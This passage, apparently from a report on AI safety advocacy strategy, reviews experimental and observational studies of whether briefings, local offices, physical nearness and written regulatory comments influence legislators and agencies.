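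Staff in each office that received the service first met with a trained policy associate, who asked about their goals and what evidence they needed. The associate then matched the office with a small team of researchers and arranged a meeting. After that, the staff could ask for fact sheets, briefings, witnesses for a hearing, or help with the wording of a bill. The researchers had training in the lobbying rules, and Crowley and colleagues state that no lobbying took place. Offices in the control group received research material that was already public.

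The first meeting was often face to face but could be remote, and the paper does not report how much of the contact was in person. It also does not compare offices that met researchers in person with offices that did not. The project invited researchers based on their expertise, free time, earlier participation and connection to the member's state, so they did not have to live in Washington.

The offices in the trial introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation in the six months after the service started. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those contained research language. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the offices with the service introduced at least one bill with such language, and that about 21% fewer introduced bills without such language. Both percentages count offices, not bills. The two groups were equally likely to introduce child and family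 bills of any kind, and they had not differed in the six months before the trial.

The 23.30% could be a relative difference or a gap in percentage points. About 65% of all the offices introduced at least one bill with research language. If the two groups were about the same size, a gap in points would mean roughly 77% against 54%, while a relative difference would mean roughly 72% against 58%. The paper gives no confidence interval for the figure, but with fewer than 50 offices in each group, the 95% interval would extend almost 20 points either side of the estimate. That interval would exclude zero only for the larger gap.

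"Research language" is also a loose measure. A bill qualified if it cited evidence, reported statistics or called for a study. By that standard, an AI bill that orders a report on dangerous models would count as much as one that bases its testing requirements on research findings. The bills had also only been introduced, and most introduced bills die in committee.

The effect on attitudes was smaller. Staff whose offices had the service rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues (p = 0.04; chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 25). They did not rate it more valuable for making specific policy decisions or defending a position. Staff knew whether they had received help, so politeness may explain some of the 7% difference.

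Even so, this is the best experimental evidence that outsiders' help can change legislative text. It also fits the theory of legislative subsidy, since the offices had volunteered and could ask for whatever saved them work. Offices seem to want this kind of help. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (2024) describes an earlier pilot in which ten congressional offices made 79 requests.

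### Briefings on bills chosen by lot

A legislator can also support someone else's bill by signing it as a cosponsor. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) studied a Southern state legislature with part-time members and few staff to test whether a briefing makes this more likely. For each of 76 legislators, Zelizer randomly picked four of 16 pending bills to help military veterans. A staffer for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' issues, then met the legislator alone and explained what problem each of the four bills addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law. He also said that the caucus had not endorsed any of them.

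Each legislator was briefed on four bills and not on the other twelve, so even in a small legislature Zelizer could compare 304 briefed pairs of legislator and bill with 912 unbriefed ones. Legislators cosponsored the bill in 13.5% of the briefed pairs and 8.1% of the unbriefed pairs. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, he estimated that briefings raised cosponsorship by 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 8.4. The unadjusted difference amounts to about 16 extra signatures, or one for every five meetings.

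Conditions for the briefings were unusually good. All 76 legislators agreed to a meeting, and 74 had one in person within three weeks. The briefings had little competition, because the legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans some years before and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. An AI safety advocate might find similar conditions in a small state legislature with no AI committee, but would not find them in Washington.

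The staffer was also an insider. In an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer says he held the meetings himself on behalf of the caucus, and his acknowledgements thank people in the legislature for sharing their office with him. He worked very close to the legislators, but he had no comparison group that received the same briefing from someone who worked elsewhere.

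A follow-up the next year came closer to that comparison. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) returned to the same legislature with another sixteen veterans bills. They randomly assigned legislators to the staffer from the earlier experiment, an advocate or neither. The advocate was a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, had once interned at the legislature and still attended caucus meetings. He travelled to the capitol several times to hold his meetings. Both men presented the same information.

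The two had almost equal access, with the advocate meeting 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and the staffer meeting 25 of 29. But legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer was assigned to explain, compared with 13.5% of those assigned to the advocate and 16.3% in the control group. At first glance, the insider won support that an outsider with the same facts did not.

The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. By chance, the staffer's share included more of two bills that were popular anyway. Once Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, his effect fell from over 10 points to 4.0, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 10. The advocate's was −1.2, with an interval of about −5 to 3. The gap between the two men is about 5 points, which is smaller than its margin of error. So the abstract's claim that the staffer was influential depends on the earlier experiment as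 much as on this one. Each role was also filled by only one person. The staffer was apparently Zelizer, who was running the research, and he may simply have been better at briefing people.

### Lobbyists' emails and a dinner

Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a Northern state whose legislature has high salaries and meets all year. In 2016, a private college's in-house lobbyist asked nearly all members to tweet their support for two items in the state budget. For one of the items, chosen at random for each member, he also emailed a page of research. He repeated this in 2017 and sent the research by post as well. In 2018, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed roughly half the members about student aid and did not contact the rest.

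| Experiment | Contact | Support in control group | Support in contacted group | Estimated effect in points (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, veterans bills | Briefing by advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| 2016, veterans bills | Briefing by caucus staffer | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| 2016, college funding | Emailed research | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
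| 2017, college funding | Emailed and posted research | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| 2018, student aid | Email from association president | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

Support means cosponsorship in the veterans experiment and a supportive tweet in the others. The intervals come from the standard errors that Camp and colleagues report. Contacting legislators in both 2016 and 2017 didn't increase support either. In 2017, 1.2% of legislators who had received the research in both years supported the item, compared with 2.4% of those who had never received it.

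Camp and colleagues summarise two other field experiments, which had mixed results. Yan (2020), in *Do Interest Groups or Constituents Influence Roll-Call Votes?*, found that a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues had lobbyists talk to legislators' staff about an education item in a state budget, either in the capitol or over dinner. Lobbying over dinner raised the legislators' public support for the item by 12 percentage points, while lobbying in the capitol had no such effect.

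If the dinner result holds up elsewhere, it is evidence that personal contact helps, but not that being close to the legislature is enough, since the lobbyists in the capitol were closer. A dinner gives the two sides more time and privacy, and it may make the guest feel obliged to the host. An advocate could fly in for one, subject to the legislature's rules on gifts. Someone who lives there could hold dinners more often, but the experiment didn't test whether further dinners would have any effect.

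### Why the results differ

The trials' results differ partly because they measured different things. Tweets about a budget item are rare, and a legislator who is quietly helping a lobbyist has little reason to announce it. One told the college lobbyist that he or she was "on board" and already talking to the chair of the higher education committee, which may have helped more than a tweet would. Cosponsorship is a better measure, but it still records support for a text that someone else has finished. The bills in Camp and colleagues' trials were largely final when the lobbyists made contact, whereas Crowley and colleagues' researchers arrived while offices were still writing and outside help could change the wording.

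The choice of legislators also matters. Camp and colleagues left party leaders out of the college experiments, in one case because the lobbyist needed to contact them regardless of random assignment. The experiments therefore tested contact with the members he considered less important. They also included nearly all the other members, both allies and opponents, whereas the theory of legislative subsidy predicts that lobbyists will work mainly with their allies. Zelizer found that information had the most effect on bills that legislators were already inclined to support. If a safety group sends the same briefing to an entire legislature, the average effect will probably be close to zero, even if the briefing is useful to a few members.

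Relationships explain less than advocates might hope. Camp and colleagues say all three of their lobbyists had strong relationships in the legislature. The veterans' advocate had known people there since his internship, and he got nearly every meeting he was supposed to get. His failure is the clearest example in these trials of access without influence. But he was asking legislators to support a cause he was known for, while the staffer represented a group of their colleagues and took no position. Legislators may have discounted the advocate's facts because they knew what he wanted, as theories of informational lobbying would predict.

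A survey experiment suggests that policymakers do listen when this suspicion is absent. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) gave local and state policymakers in a US survey established expert findings on three policy debates. Their beliefs and preferences moved towards the evidence, even when it was unwelcome to their own party. However, their survey answers had no consequences for them, and they faced no opposing lobbyist, party leader or vote. The findings were also settled. Evidence about severe AI risks is more disputed, so officials may find it easier to dismiss.

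The experiments also differed greatly in effort. The research in two of the college experiments fitted on one page, and members received the budget items among all their other emails. Crowley and colleagues' service ran for months and answered each office's own questions. But the advocate's face-to-face briefings also took effort and had no visible effect, so we can't simply conclude that more effort brings more influence.

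Legislatures are small, so low statistical power is a serious problem in this field, meaning that a trial could easily miss a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cosponsorship from 8% to 13% on a single bill, a researcher would need about 590 legislators in each group. The two groups together would be more than twice the size of Congress. Zelizer got round this by using sixteen bills.

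Low statistical power doesn't explain all of the null results, though. The intervals for the college emails exclude an effect close to the 12 points that Grose and colleagues found. The interval for the veterans' advocate ends at about 3 points, which is below Zelizer's estimate of 5 but still within Zelizer's range, so an effect of 2 or 3 points is compatible with both studies. An effect of 2 points might be enough to change the result of a close vote, but a charity could work in a state capital for years without being able to tell whether it had achieved that much.

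### No trial has moved an office

These researchers varied an email, a donor's label, a service or the person who gave a briefing, but none of them randomly assigned where an organisation has its staff. A nearby office might do more of these things, but a charity could pay for most of them without one. Apart from the repeated college emails, the trials lasted months at most, while advocates who defend placing staff near governments say the benefits build up over years.

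A foundation could test directly whether living near a legislature helps by choosing 25 state capitals at random, paying for one AI safety specialist to live in each, and giving the other 25 states the same amount of specialist time by video call. Even with all 50 states, the trial would detect only a very large effect. If 20% of the remote states adopted some safety provision, about 56% of the states with a resident specialist would have to do so for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The effect on access would be easier to study, because each state has dozens of offices that could agree to a meeting or refuse one. This design wouldn't work for Brussels, which is a single city, but a large organisation could choose at random which of its policy staff move there.

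The table shows which step in the argument for placing advocates near governments each study tested. None varied how close advocates were to legislators, so none tested whether being nearby improves access. Nor did any test whether changing a law's text makes AI safer.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Outcome | Result | Link tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | Content of an email about AI | Clicks, webinar registration and attendance | 28% more engagement with expert information, 34% more with stories | Message to attention, a step before access |
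| Kalla and Broockman | Whether offices knew that visitors were donors | Seniority of the official available | Senior officials available three to four times as often | Donations to access |
| Crowley and colleagues | Matching with researchers | Research language in introduced bills | "23.30% more" offices introduced such a bill | Access to text, before committee or floor |
| Zelizer | Which bills a caucus staffer explained | Cosponsorship | 5.0 points higher (1.6 to 8.4) | Access to support for a written bill |
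| Camp and colleagues | Briefings, emailed research and appeals | Cosponsorship, tweets | No clear effect in any of the four experiments | Access to support for a written bill or budget item |
| Grose and colleagues | Lobbying over dinner or in the capitol | Public support for a budget item | 12 points higher, after dinner only | Setting of a meeting to support |
| Lee | Expert findings in a survey | Stated beliefs and preferences | Moved towards the evidence | Information to opinion, without a meeting |

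## Studies of distance, local offices and access

Without an experiment, researchers can compare groups that have an office in Brussels or Washington with groups that don't, or look for events, such as a new flight route, that bring people closer to a capital for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Most of these studies count meetings, so they mainly test whether being nearby brings access.

### Why groups with offices get more meetings

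Groups with a Brussels office usually have more meetings with officials than groups without one, but the office may not be the reason. Groups that open an office already differ from the rest, which is known as a selection problem. A group that can afford an office can also afford good researchers and a well-known director, who would get meetings wherever they worked.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose there are 100 large groups and 100 small ones, and having an office gets any group exactly one extra meeting a year.

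| | With a Brussels office | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Large groups | 80 groups, 9 meetings each | 20 groups, 8 meetings each |
| Small groups | 20 groups, 2 meetings each | 80 groups, 1 meeting each |
| Average of all groups | 7.6 meetings | 2.4 meetings |

The raw gap between groups with and without offices is 5.2 meetings, more than five times the true effect, because most groups with offices are large. Comparing groups of the same size reduces the estimate to the true effect of one meeting.

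That correction works only for differences the researcher can measure. Public registers list budgets and staff, but not who knows whom. If the large groups with offices also tend to have directors who are friends with senior officials, the friendships might explain even the last meeting. The comparison can also mislead if a group's existing access affects its decision to open an office. A group may open one because officials have started inviting it to Brussels. Or it may open one because nobody will meet it, in which case the comparison would make offices look less useful than they are.

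Comparing groups with equal numbers of staff misses part of what a group gains by opening an office, because an office is largely made up of its staff. But this comparison comes closest to the question a charity faces, which is whether the same people would get more access in Brussels than in London.

### What predicts meetings with the Commission

The Register (2015) reported that 80% of the 7,821 organisations then on the EU's lobbying register had no recorded meeting with a European commissioner or a commissioner's team. Transparency International, the anti-corruption group that analysed the records, told EUobserver that there was "a strong link" between what a group spent and how many meetings it had. A simple comparison of groups with and without offices would therefore partly reflect differences in spending.

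Albareda (2020), in *Prioritizing professionals?*, looked for the features that bring some groups repeated meetings. He combined a 2015 survey of European interest groups with the meetings that senior Commission officials reported between December 2014 and October 2017. The groups he studied had from 1 to 116 meetings, and about eight on average. He scored each group from 0 to 3 on organisational capacity, with a point for each of these features:

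- Senior staff can hire people and control the budget.
- The group's leaders have real influence over its positions.
- It has committees for specific tasks.

A second score, for member involvement, counted whether the group had a general assembly, a say for members in its positions, and local branches.

After Albareda controlled for staff numbers and other traits, each extra point of capacity was associated with about twice as many meetings (the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.2 to 3.9 times). His model predicts about 2 meetings for a group with none of the three features and about 21 for a group with all of them, but few groups can have been at either extreme because the scores cluster around 1.8. A more realistic comparison is between one point and two, where the predicted number of meetings rises from about 4.5 to about 10. Ten extra employees were associated with only about 9% more meetings.

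Member involvement had no significant effect, although the Commission has long said that it wants to hear from representative groups. Albareda suggests that consulting members slows a group down, so its advice may arrive too late to be useful. That would also explain why delegating decisions to staff helps. But the meetings may come first, since a group that already has many of them may set up committees to handle the work.

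An earlier study, *Organizing Transmission Belts* (Albareda and Braun, 2019), reached a somewhat different conclusion about members' role. It used a random sample of 248 European associations with members from several countries. Associations that required consensus or a qualified majority for their decisions had 3.7 times the odds of holding a seat on a Commission expert group, compared with those that decided by simple majority. A position that nearly all members accept may carry more weight with officials, even if it takes longer to agree. Only 18% of the associations required more than a simple majority, so the estimate depends on fairly few cases.

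In all of Albareda and Braun's results, associations with more staff were more likely to have access. An association with ten more employees had more than double the odds of a seat on an expert group. Yet about 45% of the associations had no such seat, and 67% had no meeting with a commissioner in almost two years. All of them worked at EU level, so being active in Brussels politics is far from enough to get such a meeting.

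Eising (2007), in *Institutional Context, Organizational Resources and Strategic Choices*, used a 1998–1999 survey of 800 business associations to compare EU-level associations with national ones. The table shows his estimates of the chance of weekly contact with the Commission's working-level officials, who prepare proposals in detail. The estimates are for a federation in one industry that is average on every other measure, including budget. The last column shows how much that chance rises from the smallest budget in the survey to the largest.

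| Association | Chance of weekly contact | Rise from smallest to largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| EU-level | 18% | 46 points |
| German | 5% | 21 points |
| British | 4% | 18 points |
| French | 3% | 13 points |

The gap between 18% and 5% may reflect a benefit of working in Brussels, but it also reflects a division of labour. National associations often leave EU business to the European association they belong to, and the Commission prefers to deal with one European body instead of many national ones. A German federation that moved its staff to Brussels would still be a national body, so it might not gain the access that European associations have. Eising's survey also predates cheap video calls, so any disadvantage of distance may have shrunk.

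Money had a larger effect than any other factor on weekly contact with the Commission's working level, but a modest increase made little difference. An EU-level association that added €250,000 to an average budget of €1.59 million would be about one percentage point more likely to have weekly contact. National associations with good contacts at home tended to have more contacts in Brussels too, so the two kinds of access seem to support each other. Associations that relied on the media and public campaigns had less contact with the Commission's working level. Eising thinks groups campaign because officials won't see them, and that campaigning also makes officials less willing to see them.

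Alves (2019), in *Corporate political strategies in Europe*, found that political knowledge predicted how much access a firm had to the Commission. A firm can build up this knowledge near the institutions, but it can also hire someone who already has it.

These studies show that groups already in Brussels differ widely in how much access they have, and that money, staff and the freedom to act quickly account for part of the difference. They cannot show whether a Brussels office matters once budget and staff are equal. Albareda sampled only groups with a presence in Brussels, Albareda and Braun studied only associations that operated at EU level, and Eising did not record who had an office in Brussels.

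### Where groups look for access

The 2015 survey also asked groups how often they sought access to each EU institution, whether or not they got it. In an analysis of 734 replies, business groups and other groups sought access to Commission departments equally often, but differed later in the process. Business groups had 48% higher odds than other groups of seeking frequent access to the Parliament's rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, and 31% lower odds of seeking it to ordinary members, who have less influence over the text. The largest gap was at the EU's regulatory agencies, where business groups had 128% higher odds.

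One explanation is that the Commission encourages charities to take part in its early consultations, which leaves them little money for the later stages. If so, a safety charity with one person in Brussels should save some of that person's time for the months after a law passes. The survey doesn't establish this, because a charity may approach ordinary members for other reasons, such as showing supporters that it is active.

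Politics can also change who gets access, even when no office moves. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026) cites an analysis by the news service Table.Media of meetings with commissioners' offices. Non-governmental organisations' share of these meetings fell from 22% in President von der Leyen's first term to 16% under the current Commission, while individual companies now have 40% and trade associations 29%. The Good Lobby, which campaigns for more equal access, connects the fall with the Commission's turn from the Green Deal towards competitiveness. It is much less likely that the share fell because large numbers of these organisations left Brussels.

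All the counts of Commission meetings are incomplete. Until December 2024, only commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of departments had to publish their meetings. According to Transparency International EU's *New data more corporate access*, the duty now covers all managers, about 1,100 more officials. It still doesn't cover the desk officers who write first drafts. In Eising's survey, 14.5% of associations had weekly contact with the Commission's working level and only 2.6% with its political leaders. If being nearby mostly helps with informal contact at the lower level, the public records would miss most of the benefit.

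The Parliament's records are even harder to use. According to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?*, members enter the same organisation under different names, so researchers cannot consistently match a meeting to the group's headquarters or resources. Only slightly more than half of members record meetings in a way that avoids this problem.

### Judging an office by its results

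*Corporate lobbying in Brussels* (Gonçalves, 2020), a master's thesis on 300 companies, is one of the few studies to include a Brussels office as a separate factor. Among companies on the EU register, those with an office were not noticeably more profitable than those without one. Companies that had more Commission meetings earned a higher return on their assets, but this may be because profitable companies find it easier to get meetings. Profit is also a poor measure of what an office achieves, because an office might win a useful exemption that makes no visible difference to a multinational's accounts.

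For a regional government, EU funding is a more direct measure. *Regional lobbying and structural funds* (Rodríguez-Pose and Courty, 2018) assesses the offices that regions keep in Brussels by the amounts the EU committed and paid to each region. Even so, regions without an office are hard to find, since most regions in the older member states have one. An AI safety charity has no comparable sum to count, and the skills that win a grant may not help it change a clause in a law.

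The Commission's meeting records would allow a better test of access. A researcher could follow groups that opened a Brussels office between, say, 2018 and 2024, and compare each group's meetings before and after the opening with those of groups that opened an office two years later. Because both sets of groups chose to open offices, this would remove much of the selection problem, but not all of it. A charity that opened an office in 2021 because the Commission had just proposed the AI Act would probably have had more meetings that year even if it had stayed in London.

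### From meetings to decisions

Even if offices bring meetings, those meetings may not change decisions. In the EU, Logeart (2025) compared organisations that had access to policymakers with similar ones that did not, and found that those with access were more likely to get what they wanted. The link was stronger for organisations that had more meetings or met more senior officials. But matching similar organisations accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, so an unusually persuasive case could still explain both a group's extra meetings and its success.

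Logeart then used turnover among policymakers between terms to test why access helps. When an official leaves, a group loses a contact but keeps its information and its knowledge of how the institutions work. If access helped mainly by letting groups pass on information, turnover should matter little. She found that political connections accounted for most of the effect, more than information, institutional knowledge or the quality of the organisation.

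This fits poorly with theories that officials listen to advocates because their research is useful, since good research should be just as useful to an official's successor. It gives some support to spending years building relationships in Brussels, but it also means that those relationships can lose their value every five years, when a new Commission and Parliament take office. Advocates can also have connections to an official without living nearby.

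*Foreign Influence in US Politics* (Grotteria, Miller and Naaraayanan, 2024) uses the contact reports of lobbyists for foreign clients to study more than 230,000 in-person meetings from 2000 to 2018, most of them with members of Congress. The lobbyists kept meeting legislators who had left the committees relevant to their clients, which suggests that they valued the relationships beyond the next decision. Countries whose lobbyists had more meetings received more US aid, and companies from those countries received larger subsidies in the districts of the legislators the lobbyists met.

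A country that matters to the United States might get both more meetings and more money, so Grotteria and colleagues looked at what happened when a legislator died. Among foreign companies that received subsidies in the legislator's area, they compared those whose government's representatives had met the legislator with the rest. After the death, companies in the first group became 5 percentage points less likely to receive a subsidy than the others, and the amounts fell by 70% in relative terms.

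The timing of a death has little to do with lobbying, and both kinds of company lost the same local politician, so the comparison rules out a general decline in the area's influence as the explanation. But it does not separate the effect of the meetings from that of the rest of the relationship. A legislator with family or business ties to Japan might have both welcomed Japanese lobbyists and favoured Japanese companies, and the death would end both. The study also does not cover telephone calls, and it measures money, which politicians can give to one company much more easily than they can rewrite a law for it.

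### Flights, seats and remote capitals

New air routes can serve as a natural experiment, in which an event changes one thing for some people and not for others, much as a researcher might do on purpose. When a member of Congress gained an airport with direct flights to and from Washington, the member's probability of running for re-election rose by about 1.6 percentage points. So even a modest saving in travel can affect what people do. But the result concerns legislators, who may travel to Washington most weeks, while advocates might go once a month. Airlines also tend to add routes where the local economy is growing, and that growth could be another reason for a politician to run again.

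Researchers could use the same flights to test whether groups near a newly connected airport hold more meetings in Washington or hire fewer lobbyists there. Published studies of that kind are hard to find, and without one, nobody can say how much access an advocate loses by living a flight away from Washington.

Seating in the European Parliament is a cleaner test of nearness, though over a few metres instead of hundreds of kilometres. Most members sit alphabetically within their political group, so they don't choose their neighbours. In *Peer Effects in Legislative Voting*, Harmon, Fisman and Kamenica (2019) found that seating two members of the same party next to each other reduced how often they voted differently by 7%. The effect was stronger in close votes and between members from the same country.

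The Parliament meets in both Brussels and Strasbourg, with somewhat different seating. Members who had sat together still disagreed less often when they were seated apart, which suggests that some of the influence comes from getting to know each other, not just from copying a neighbour's vote without discussion.

This is the best evidence that physical nearness by itself can change political behaviour. However, it applies to colleagues who already share a party and spend many hours side by side, and an outside organisation cannot create those conditions by renting a nearby office. A specialist who works inside a member's office comes closer to them, so the result supports placing people inside an institution more than placing them near it.

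*Isolated Capital Cities, Accountability, and Corruption* (Campante and Do, 2014) compared US states whose capital is where most people live, such as Massachusetts with Boston, with states whose capital is far from the main cities, such as Illinois with Springfield. States with isolated capitals had more corruption, and more money went into their state campaigns. Newspapers covered state politics less when their readers lived further from the capital, and people who lived far away knew less about state politics and voted less often in state elections.

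These states chose their capitals long before anyone worried about AI, so advocates' decisions today cannot explain the pattern. But there are only 50 states, and those with isolated capitals differ in other ways, such as how their populations are spread out. The study did not measure advocates' access, but it suggests that a resident advocate would be more unusual in Springfield or Albany than in Boston, and might get noticed more easily. Companies' lobbyists would also benefit from the lack of attention to isolated capitals and the greater role of campaign money there.

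China's high-speed railways would suit a similar study, because they cut the journey to Beijing for many cities on known dates. But China has no public register of lobbying meetings, so researchers could not count meetings as they can in Brussels. The available evidence concerns how distance affects the government's control of companies. *Hayek, Local Information, and Commanding Heights* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines decisions to hand state-owned companies over to lower levels of government. A government was more likely to hand over a distant company, especially where communication was difficult, presumably because officials knew less about it. This pattern was much weaker for companies in strategic industries under the central government.

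China's leaders treat AI as strategic, so they may stay informed about a developer in Hangzhou or Shenzhen despite the distance. A leading company may therefore not gain much from being based in Beijing, but we can't assume the same of a university researcher with a safety proposal. Technical standards could provide some of the missing evidence. Chinese national standards name the organisations that drafted them, so an analyst could check whether companies and universities joined more drafting groups after high-speed rail connected their city to Beijing.

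## Written comments as a way to influence rules from anywhere

A charity can send a written comment from any city, and writing one usually takes just some staff time, so comments are the main alternative to placing staff near governments. They are also easier to study than meetings, because agencies publish most of them along with the proposed and final rules.

### Who supplies evidence about AI

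Companies that develop AI usually know more about it than the officials who regulate it. If the companies submit so much technical material that no one else can match or check it, they may gain control over an agency's decisions, which legal scholars call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in comments to US federal agencies.

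They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for AI-related dockets that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. A docket is the public file on one proposed rule or request for information. They found 40 dockets from 10 agencies, although one of their regression tables lists only 26. The search returned 13,698 comments. They dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They then removed unreadable files and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments.

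A language model extracted every citation from these comments. The team checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model had found between 81% and 90% of the citations, and about a fifth of what it returned was wrong. The team then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and the commenters into six types. Because longer comments cite more, they compared the types of commenter at equal comment length. The table shows how many citations each type made for every one made by a business, with 95% intervals.

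| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 (1.7–3.3) | 8.2 (4.6–14.6) | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 (1.8–3.0) | 3.4 (2.2–5.3) | 2.2 (1.3–3.6) |
| Government bodies | 2.2 (1.3–3.6) | 5.6 (2.2–14.3) | 2.8 (0.9–8.6) |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 (1.3–2.1) | 1.1 (0.7–1.8) | 3.3 (2.1–5.4) |
| Individuals | 0.6 (0.5–0.8) | 0.6 (0.4–1.0) | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) |

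A business comment of typical length has about four citations, mostly to websites, while a comment of the same length from a university or civil society organisation has more than nine. Trade associations cite far more law than the companies they often represent, and Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with the associations making the legal case.

Citations are an imperfect measure of evidence. A developer may cite nothing and still give the agency information that nobody else has, such as how it tests its own models. Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the range of options that officials consider, because these organisations cite many kinds of sources. But a campaign group can cite many sources that all support the same policy, and the team did not examine what commenters used their citations for. Their results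 count against the idea that companies overwhelm AI regulators with references, but an agency may still give more weight to what companies tell it.

Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for more than half of the 3,817 self-citations. These 38 included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities, so heavy self-citation is a habit of particular organisations more than of industry. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% were preprints (papers that had not yet passed peer review), compared with about 39% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations. A preprint may be the only evidence about a new model, so a safety group that avoided preprints might have little to cite.

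### Whether comments change US rules

Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence changed a decision, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. The evidence on that question comes from other subjects, mainly finance and the environment.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee analysed over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Businesses influenced the content of the final rules, and other commenters did not. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little evidence of a bias towards business.

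Money seems to matter among businesses too. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* summarises a study by Carpenter and colleagues of more than 260,000 comments on the US financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Agencies reused more text from the comments of wealthier organisations. Companies worth over $10 billion used about 1,000 technical terms, and smaller companies about 100. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more words from that comment appearing in the final rule. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that "sophistication appears to buy changes to policy documents". If so, a charity might do better to pay a lawyer, who can work from anywhere, than to rent an office near government. But wealthy organisations also have lobbyists who meet officials, and those meetings may explain part of their success.

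Allies may partly make up for a lack of money. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes research by Dwidar, who finds that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. An AI safety group could try writing joint comments with, say, a trade union and a hospital association.

Agencies often cite comments without acting on them. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran and colleagues summarise, Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

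Agencies have good reason to cite comments because they have a legal duty to respond to them. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, the Supreme Court recast this duty about a decade ago as a procedural requirement in its own right. Commenters also write for the courts. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, cite research in which organised interests submitted massive comments that seemed designed to fill the record for later lawsuits. If a safety charity counts how often an agency cites it, the count may therefore reflect how carefully the agency's lawyers work rather than the charity's influence on the rule.

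Even the remaining third of Love's citations doesn't measure influence, because an agency that has already decided to change a rule can cite any comment that supports the change.

A comment's chance of success also depends on what it asks for. According to the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the policy. An AI safety group would probably find it easier to persuade an agency to define "serious incident" more precisely than to require outside testing. The clearer definition might still be useful if companies would otherwise avoid reporting incidents.

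Comments on a rule's legal basis got the most detailed answers but rarely changed the policy. This looks inconsistent with Carpenter and colleagues' result on legal citations, but the way reused words were counted may explain the difference. Agencies publish a final rule with a long preamble that answers comments. If the count includes the preamble, an agency could add to it by repeating a lawyer's argument at length while rejecting it.

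The most detailed recent evidence, from *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), is also the least encouraging for commenters. The study analysed 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), some chosen at random and others because they were extreme cases. It examined changes to individual obligations, such as a pollution threshold, a deadline or a reporting duty, as well as to whole rules. Rules that drew more engagement changed more. But within a single rulemaking, neither the amount of engagement with an obligation nor the type of commenter was clearly associated with how the obligation changed. Most revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed.

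Controversial rules may attract more comments and also be revised more for other reasons, such as pressure from the White House. If so, a study that compared only whole rules would overstate the effect of comments. Comments may also work indirectly, for example if an objection to one deadline leads the agency to rethink several others. Either way, Fan and Yao's results are hard to reconcile with the view that comments are the main cause of changes to individual obligations. But the results cover only one agency, and much of its work concerns pollutants that scientists have studied for decades. An agency writing its first AI rule might have more to learn from outsiders.

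Mass campaigns seem to have little effect on rules. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services* cites a study of EPA rules by Balla and colleagues, who found that such campaigns generally affected neither procedures nor outcomes. The review also describes an apparent exception. In 2022, the agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, proposed to exclude people with Down syndrome from coverage for an Alzheimer's treatment. Their relatives and carers sent more than 1,000 comments, over 10% of the total, and the agency dropped the exclusion and said so. These people had personal knowledge relevant to one specific clause, which most signatories of an AI petition would lack.

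Topazian and colleagues (2024) surveyed 115 former EPA regulators about comments and found that they valued data and technical recommendations. This should favour universities and safety researchers. However, the survey recorded the regulators' opinions, not their decisions, and they may like to think of themselves as guided by evidence. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the advantage that businesses had in the 2006 study, unless companies supply data that academics cannot, such as what a requirement would cost them.

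### What the EU's AI consultation recorded

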